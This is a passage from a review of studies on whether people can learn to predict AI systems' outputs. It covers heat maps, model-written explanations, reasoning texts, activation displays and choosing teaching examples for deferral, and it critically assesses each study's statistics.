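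The scoring also rewarded general impressions over accurate judgments of each block. Suppose the system got a count right and an action wrong in one block. Someone who ranked the count higher would have described that block correctly, but their ranking would have correlated less well with the system's average accuracy. Attention maps may have helped partly by distracting people from individual results.

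Selvaraju and colleagues also found that their maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same predictions.

### Heat maps for image classifiers

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heat maps help people predict a network's output. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, including correct detections, misses and false alarms. Half the participants also saw a heat map for each example, made by tracing the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. The test photographs had no maps, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer.

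People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (*p* = 0.045). Half the participants in each group also saw the network's confidence scores, which made no significant difference. This fits the earlier result with the five bars.

A gain of 5.6 points is small, and the final score was still poor. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, counting false alarms, so someone who always predicted that it would report the animal would have scored 71.4%. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network as a whole.

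People had most trouble with the network's errors. Across all groups, they were right about 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. The researchers caution that they didn't design the study to compare these kinds of case, but the pattern resembles the optimism of the untrained workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study.

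The maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, 83.9% of the features were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among people who saw no maps. This might not always help, because a map can't highlight the brightness or contrast of a whole photograph, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps could lead people to neglect such features. Maps also show very little when the network has missed an animal, because there is hardly any evidence to colour in.

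### When heat maps help

A much larger study shows that the benefit depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to predict which of two labels a classifier would give a picture. They saw five examples with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with new examples. With the examples, some participants saw only the classifier's answers, and others also saw one of six kinds of heat map. Nobody saw a heat map while making predictions.

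The study had three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families that people couldn't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when.

In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's answer in the final test, for two of the six kinds of map. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the picture.

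| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Answers and an unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Answers and Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Answers and SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

The clearest case in which seeing internal states as well as behaviour helped more than seeing behaviour alone is the husky and wolf task, where Grad-CAM added 21 points. The people who saw only answers had the same 15 examples, but most of them probably kept looking at the animals. A map that highlights the snow corrects this mistake quickly.

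Three kinds of map, including SmoothGrad but not Grad-CAM, helped significantly over the three tests with the leaves, but none did with the foxes. The unrelated map highlighted whatever stood out visually in the picture, regardless of the classifier. It gave no clear benefit in any task, so the gains probably didn't come from people paying more attention to pictures with a map.

Colin and colleagues considered several reasons why the maps failed for the foxes. One was that the maps might not be faithful, meaning they didn't highlight the pixels the classifier relied on. The usual check is to delete the highlighted pixels and see how far the classifier's score falls. But maps that did well on this check were no more useful to people, and some that did best were among the least useful.

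A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps show people where to look, but not which features matter there. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, for example, a person still doesn't know whether pointed or rounded ears matter. With only three tasks, this is still a hypothesis, but it would also explain the visual question answering results, where a map centred on a group of people doesn't show whether the model will answer "3" or "4".

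Researchers can test the role of correctness more directly by making the maps themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict a simulated classifier of time series (measurements plotted over time). The researchers knew which part of each plot determined the classifier's answer, so they could give different groups maps that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. As in Colin and colleagues' study, participants did not see the maps during the test.

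### Tables and film reviews

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on their film review model and on another that used a person's record to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Not all came from internal states. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. People then see the five features in that sum with their weights.

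In the forward test, people saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. Afterwards they saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The researchers collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests with undergraduates.

LIME improved predictions for the income records by 11.25 points (95% confidence interval about ±9 points, *p* = 0.014). For film reviews it added only 1 point, and no method helped significantly. One likely reason is that every income record has the same few fields, so what someone learns about a field from one record applies to the next, while the words that matter in one review may never appear in another.

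A method that showed people the most similar known case, called a prototype, improved their predictions about changed versions of an input (counterfactuals) by 9.53 points (*p* = 0.032) but didn't help with new inputs. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may work only when people can see them next to the input. In one example, the model rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. Three of six predictions for it were correct without an explanation, and five of six with LIME or a prototype.

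These gains may be due to chance. Only one of the ten comparisons by type of data was significant, and only one of the ten by type of test. Even if explanations had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Colin and colleagues also object that the round with explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that some of the methods without a significant effect may have helped.

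### Game-playing agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group got only this feedback. The other three also saw heat maps of what influenced the agent, bars showing its expected reward for each action, or both.

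The bars split the agent's expected score for an action *a* in situation *s* by type of reward *c*, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, so that *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q꜀*(*s*, *a*). The agent picks the action with the highest total. Explanations appeared only after each prediction, so people had to apply what they had learned to the next decision.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. People who had seen both displays gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (*p* = 0.005). Some noticed things that would have been very hard to learn from behaviour. For example, the agent predicted large penalties for harming friendly units, even though it attacked them only when it had no other option. These predictions were left over from training, when it had sometimes acted at random and hit them. Only eight participants noticed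 this mismatch, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

Better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. The best display varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. In one case the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. In three other decisions, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. One participant with no displays correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen.

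*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found that maps of the objects that influenced an agent playing Pacman helped people predict its moves no more than plain screenshots did.

Displays also take time to read. In Anderson and colleagues' study, people with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without a display predicted correctly, so they had little need for one. The researchers suggest showing explanations only when people ask for them.

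## Can people learn to predict a large language model?

The visual question answering model in the 2017 and 2018 experiments chose from a fixed list of answers and always gave the same answer to the same photograph and question. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, write free text instead and are harder to predict for several reasons.

A large language model can produce so many different outputs that people's exact guesses almost never match. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* proposes a multiple-choice test. For example, if a model's explanation is that names are important in its summaries, researchers could mix its next summary with fakes that leave the names out, and ask people to pick the real one. Most researchers avoid the problem by using questions with yes/no or other short answers.

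A model's behaviour also depends on the prompt, the text it receives. Adding "Please answer this question" can make a model's answers worse, according to research cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). Developers and users can change a model's behaviour further with a system prompt, standing instructions given before the conversation starts. What a person learns about a model in one application may therefore not hold in another.

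Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model's explanations of its answers can vary in the same way. This randomness limits how accurate anyone's predictions can be. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, a person who knows this will still be right only 80% of the time at best.

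Fluent text can lead people to compare a language model with a person. Someone who can explain calculus can usually add, but a language model may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. Researchers call this pattern the "jagged frontier". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

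### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude about a model from a single answer. Their "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question *x′*.

In an online survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school and professional exam subjects and reasoning puzzles that are difficult for language models. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates.

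For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds of the survey.

BERT's success suggests that people generalise in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT would rank them correctly about 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was correct would do so about 60% of the time. Wrong answers had more influence than correct ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one.

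People who see a language model answer one question often misjudge how it will do on others. For example, Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly answered a question about which position a football player ended up in after several players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

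Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. They realise the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it only those ten questions and get ten correct answers. They conclude that the second model can do all three kinds, so they give it all 30 questions and get 20 correct answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the user is better off with the first model.

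To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight of them. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's expectation, the score for one question is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The first part rewards confidence in correct answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger *α* gives more weight to the wrong answers. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% for *α* = 1 and 99% for *α* = 99. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1.

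| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. This is probably because a stronger model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

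The differences at the 99% threshold are small, though. The score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and judging by the figures, people's average confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The researchers calculated the scores from BERT's estimates of people's expectations, using 500 pairs of questions for each model. GPT-4 made fewer errors, so its score depends on fewer cases. The ranking at 99% could therefore be partly due to chance. The stronger finding is that after seeing one answer, people were too confident in every model on the questions it got wrong.

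### Practice with feedback

One answer is very little to learn from, whereas workers in the visual question answering experiments had 50 examples with feedback. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 gave people similar practice in predicting a language model or agent, though researchers have tested onboarding for multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), one of the closest studies, had 577 people practise with a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts.

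The first phase had ten rounds. In each round, participants saw a sketch of a diagram and a prompt describing it, predicted whether the tool would draw the diagram correctly, and then saw what it produced. They earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. The researchers had planted errors in one, three or five of the ten results, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

In the second phase, participants could pay to use the tool on new diagrams, and each success earned them 50 cents. They stated the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth, which is 50 cents multiplied by their estimate of the chance of success.

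| Errors seen in ten examples | Average bid | Bid if the person expected the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, when the observed success rates would have justified a fall of 20 cents. The smaller fall was partly reasonable, because ten examples are a small sample and participants now had to write the prompts themselves, which gave them another way to fail. But if they had reduced every bid by the same proportion to allow for this, the highest average bid would have been 1.8 times the lowest, rather than 1.3 times.

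Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, partly because Raux and Dreyfuss found in 2025 that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after it fails at an easy task. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16).

One possible explanation is that both patterns were easy to spot. The researchers distinguish between whether a system fails where people expect it to and how clearly people can see where it fails. A calculator is very unlike a person, for example, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. If this is right, a familiarisation phase could help people predict a very unusual system, as long as its failures follow a pattern they can notice.

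The experiment can't show whether practice improves predictions, because its main outcome was how much people would pay. The study doesn't report whether their predictions became more accurate over the ten examples. The planted errors also depended only on the diagram's complexity, and it may be much harder to find a pattern in a real language model's errors. The researchers suggest testing subtler patterns next, such as errors on diagrams with unusual characters in their labels.

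### Explanations that the model writes

Unlike the visual question answering model, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. People might be able to use that explanation to predict its other answers without having to watch many examples.

These explanations can mislead. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to get there, but it answered "no" to that question.

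To find out how often this happens, Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each of them. If *C* is the set of questions for which it implied an answer, *h*(*x′*) is that answer and *o*(*x′*) is what the model actually answered, the explanation's precision is the share of matches:

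precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ 1[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)]

On yes/no questions that required several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) or explained the answer afterwards.

The study had no comparison group that predicted the answers without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to these fairly high figures. On average, the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they were about as accurate on the related questions, someone who knew the facts and always predicted the correct answer would have scored nearly as well.

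More convincing explanations were not more precise. Annotators rated how factually correct and logical the explanations were, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision. Disagreement between annotators can't fully explain this, because their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. The researchers warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

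Hong and Roth's January 2026 study of GPT-4 included the missing comparison. Explanations raised people's accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4% but made them much more confident. The test used seven changed versions of each of 50 questions.

The gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Participants also always made the predictions with explanations second, so practice may have contributed to the increases in both accuracy and confidence. They would have needed feedback to find out that their extra confidence was mostly unjustified.

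The results depended on how the researchers changed the question. When the new question included extra facts, people's accuracy rose from 76% without explanations to 82% with them. When it reversed an assumption, for example by replacing the king of France with a president, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

The participants' comments help explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. But some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

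### Explanations tested on AI predictors

Explanations look more useful when other AI models make the predictions. In the same study, Hong and Roth gave the task to two language models. Explanations improved the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points on average and the weaker one's by about 30. Part of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often, since they could decline to predict for lack of information.

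*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case. Most of these cases came from real records that differed from the original in no more than two details, such as the patient's age.

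If *A*₀ is the accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ the accuracy with them, the researchers' measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For example, an increase from 80% to 85% is a quarter of the possible improvement. The models' explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. By the same measure, the people in Hong and Roth's study achieved about 5%, although their task was different.

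Randomness in the models' answers accounts for part of the remaining gap, but most of the errors had other causes. The researchers asked two of the models the same questions many times and calculated the gain for a perfect predictor, which always chooses the model's most common answer. This gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. This consistent difference suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could also provide, such as which details of a case matter.

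Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, although a person who had read the explanation would probably have predicted that it would drive straight on again.

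*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth's follow-up from June 2026, found larger effects for one kind of explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about a passage of text. The share of answers it predicted exactly rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it saw the reasoning a model had written before answering another question on the same passage. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4.5 points. Naming the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, while a more fluent text that a language model had written from the same kind of evidence added only about 2.

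The written reasoning probably helped mainly by making the passage easier to understand. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so only about a quarter of the benefit was specific to Llama.

These results with AI predictors don't show that people would benefit as much, and the studies with people used much older models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than three years before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models of late 2026. The newest models tested by Mayne and colleagues are about a year behind these. In their tests, explanations became more useful as models grew within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. So there is little reason to assume that the explanations of today's models are much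 better guides to their behaviour, though only new tests could settle this.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer models write a long reasoning text before they answer, and users may treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text affect later ones.

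They used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two models from the first half of 2025, which are about a year and a half behind those of late 2026. The models solved 15 simple school mathematics problems. The researchers then removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. With randomness switched off, any change had to come from the removal. If *M* is the model, *q* the problem and *s*₁ to *sₜ* the sentences, then sentence *sₜ* depends on an earlier sentence *s꜀* if:

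*M*(*q*, all sentences before *sₜ*) differs in meaning from *M*(*q*, the same sentences without *s꜀*)

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question showed the reasoning up to a certain sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the later sentence, and they saw how the changed version would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither familiarity with AI nor a scientific background made a significant difference.

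Agreement between participants was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was correct on only about 40% of those questions. Participants' accuracy also differed between the models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B.

One of the questions shows why the task was so hard. The problem was about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which contains no facts, because without it the model started working on something else. Another marked sentence looks like the obvious choice because it had already given the distance, but the model could still get the distance from the problem itself.

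The experiment therefore shows that people misjudge how one sentence leads to another, which matters if they want to use the text to understand how the model works. It provides less evidence about how well people can predict answers. The models solved all of these problems correctly, so a participant could have misunderstood every step and still predicted the final answer. Participants also got no feedback. A person who saw the result of each removal might learn that phrases like "step by step" matter.

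### Showing users a chatbot's activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 ordinary users to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Half of them saw a chart, based on a language model's internal states, of the personality their prompt was likely to produce. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that was far from the strongest even then.

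The researchers turned the model's activations into trait scores in several steps. For empathy, for example:

1. Another language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for a compassionate chatbot and the other for a detached one. It also wrote 40 questions about situations that call for empathy, such as a friend losing a job.
2. Llama answered every question under every system prompt, which produced 400 responses. A third model checked whether each response showed the intended trait, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
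3. The researchers averaged Llama's activations over the empathetic responses and over the detached ones. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gave a list of numbers *b* representing the direction of empathy inside the model.
4. When a participant wrote a system prompt, the software took the activations *a* at the end of the prompt and measured how far they pointed in that direction: *s* = (*a* · *b*)/‖*b*‖.
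5. It then rescaled the score so that 1 matched the strongest result from a set of prompts that the researchers had generated to be as empathetic as possible, and −1 matched the strongest result for the opposite.

To check the scores, the researchers generated system prompts intended to produce each trait at five different levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This check shows that the scores reflect the level intended in the prompt, but not how the chatbot behaves over a long conversation.

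Before seeing any scores, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than its scores indicated, and less formal, serious and sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree).

This doesn't necessarily mean that people misjudged how their chatbots would behave, because Karny and colleagues compared the predictions with activation scores rather than with the chatbots' replies. The comparison also depends on how the activation scores were scaled. A participant might reasonably give a warm chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy, but its activation score would be much lower if the researchers' most extreme prompt had set a very high maximum. Participants were better at judging relative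 differences. For all 15 traits, those who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots with higher scores for it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

The study also can't show whether the display improved predictions, because participants made their predictions before it appeared and didn't repeat them afterwards. After the conversation, participants rated their own ability to foresee unintended behaviour, and those who had seen the display rated it no higher than the others. They didn't revise their prompts more often either, and their chatbots didn't end up with different traits.

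People who saw the display did report more trust in their chatbot, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for the others (*p* = 0.042). The researchers conclude that the display increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The group with the display started out slightly more trusting, and its trust didn't rise significantly more than the other group's during the experiment.

Participants rated the display's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and it may sometimes have given a useful warning. One participant had asked for honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and then received false information. To find out whether such warnings improve people's mental models, researchers would have to collect predictions after the display appears and compare them with what the chatbot then writes.

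## Which examples should people be shown, and in what order?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not choose their 50 training photographs for what each one would teach. The exception was the montage variant, which grouped photographs by the model's answer and taught people less. Unselected examples can easily miss a weakness. If a system fails only on questions about plants, and 2% of questions are about plants, about 36% of people who see 50 random examples will see no failures. A designer who knows about the weakness can include examples of it in the teaching set (the examples chosen for a familiarisation phase).

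*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) gives a method for choosing examples that teach people when to defer, which means letting the system's answer stand instead of giving their own. Whether someone should defer depends on their own accuracy as well as the system's, so two people may need different lessons about the same system. If an AI system gets 60% of the questions on a topic right, someone who would get 80% right should answer for themselves, while someone who would get 40% right should defer.

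### A model of the learner

To choose examples, a program needs a model of what a person will learn from each one. Mozannar and colleagues assume that people start with a habit for deciding when to defer to the AI, and depart from it only when a question reminds them of a teaching example. They took the idea from cognitive science research, which suggests that people make complex decisions by recalling similar cases.

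Let *zᵢ* be a teaching example and *rᵢ* its lesson, where 1 means "defer" and 0 means "answer yourself". *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) measures how similar a new question *z* is to that example. The example comes to mind if the similarity is above a threshold *γᵢ*, so each example has a region of questions around it to which the person applies its lesson. If *B*(*z*) is the set of examples that come to mind, the person's decision is:

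*r*(*z*) = the *k* (0 or 1) with the larger Σ *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) · 1[*rᵢ* = *k*], summed over *B*(*z*), if *B*(*z*) is not empty

*r*(*z*) = *g*₀(*z*), the person's starting habit, if *B*(*z*) is empty

Each remembered example counts as a vote, and closer examples count for more. People might plausibly start by deferring to the AI whenever their own chance of error seems too high.

The program also needs a sample of questions with known answers, the AI's results on them, and an estimate of how often the person gets each kind of question right. It starts with an empty teaching set and tries every candidate example with every possible region size. For each pair, it calculates how many errors the person would make after learning that lesson. It adds the pair that reduces errors the most, then repeats the search. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the best immediate gain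 at each step.

Suppose there are four topics with 25 questions each, and the person never defers at first:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's errors | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| AI's errors | 2 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 37 |
| Change if the person defers | −8 | +15 | −10 | +5 | |

The program first picks an example from topic three, where deferring to the AI cuts the total number of errors from 35 to 25. It then picks an example from topic one, which cuts the total to 17. Examples from topics two and four don't help, because the person already answers those questions themselves and does better on them than the AI.

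The same figures lead to the opposite teaching set when the person starts with a different habit. Someone who always defers makes 37 errors. Learning to answer topic two themselves helps them most, cutting the total to 22. Learning to answer topic four next also brings the total to 17.

### What the greedy method guarantees

A greedy method can miss the best combination of examples, but Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can lose. If *L*(∅) is the number of errors before teaching, *L*(*D\**) the number after the best possible set of *m* examples, and *L*(*Dₘ*) the number after the greedy set of the same size, then:

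*L*(*Dₘ*) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) *L*(*D\**) + (1/*e*) *L*(∅)

Since 1/*e* is about 0.37, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. The proof shows that each step closes at least 1/*m* of the remaining gap to the best set. After *m* steps, at most (1 − 1/*m*)*ᵐ* of the original gap is left, which is never more than 1/*e*. With two examples and the figures above, the formula guarantees at most about 24 errors. The greedy method reaches 17, the fewest possible, because the four topics don't overlap.

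The guarantee requires that a single decision be correct throughout each remembered region. Without this assumption, two examples with opposite lessons could cover the same question, and adding the second could overturn a decision that was already right. The assumption is hard for real topics to meet. If the AI's five errors in topic three all concern one subtopic that the person knows perfectly, the lesson "defer on topic three" leaves five errors that the person could avoid with a narrower lesson. The program can use only regions with one correct decision, but these may be small, so it may need more examples to cover the same questions. The proof also assumes that people learn exactly the region the teacher intends.

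Mozannar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated learners who followed their model. One simulated person recognised six of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. Four examples chosen by the method raised the combined accuracy of this person and an image classifier from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four chosen only to be representative of the images raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%, so careful selection mattered mainly when the session was very short.

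Another simulation tested what information about the person the program needs to choose examples. It measured how far learners' accuracy fell below that of someone who always made the better choice between deferring and answering. The gap was 16.7 points without teaching and 6.4 after 30 examples chosen with full information. It was 6.9 when the program had no information about the person's starting habit, and 13.5 when it had none about which questions the person would get wrong. The starting habit may have mattered little because there were only 15 topics, so 30 examples could cover most of them.

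### A test with 150 workers

The researchers recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the experiment with people, 50 for each of three groups. Workers read Wikipedia passages and answered questions that required them to combine several facts. They could type an answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The taught workers couldn't see the AI's answer before pressing the button, so they had to rely on their mental model of the AI.

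The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as plants, films, soccer and politics, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. They had first examined a real question answering model, but found only a few small areas where it was unusually weak. One of these depended on wording, as the model did poorly when asked what two people or places had "in common". People would have learned much less about that model from examples organised by topic.

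The greedy method chose nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. For each one, workers went through four steps:

1. They answered the question or deferred.
2. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They saw two similar questions from the edge of the region, which called for opposite decisions, along with the ten words most typical of the region.
4. They wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

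They then answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their own rules still on the screen. The AI was right on seven of these and wrong on eight.

The second group learned from examples chosen with LIME, one of the explanation methods in Hase and Bansal's study. These workers answered nine examples and wrote rules about them, then looked at nine more. The third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Answers that shared words with the correct one received partial credit.

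| | Taught | Taught with LIME examples | Untaught, could see the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2% | 52.9% | 57.6% |
| Score when answering themselves | 67.6% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Score when deferring | 50.7% | 48.1% | 57.8% |
| Share of questions deferred | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

Of the 50 taught workers, 25 wrote accurate rules, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants," compared with 14 of the 50 workers with LIME examples (*p* = 0.02). Of the other 25 taught workers, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as the AI's ability to compare release dates, and 11 wrote something irrelevant.

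The comparison with LIME doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of examples, because the LIME group also didn't get the contrasting questions or the typical words. Those additions may have made the difference, since contrasting examples also seemed to help in Horter and colleagues' robot study.

### Whether the workers learned when to defer

Overall, the taught workers scored about as well as untaught workers who could see the AI's answer. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar concludes that the taught workers could simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it, but the deferral scores don't support this. The AI was right on 46.7% of the questions, so someone who deferred at random would have scored about 46.7% on the questions they deferred. The taught workers scored 50.7% on theirs, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

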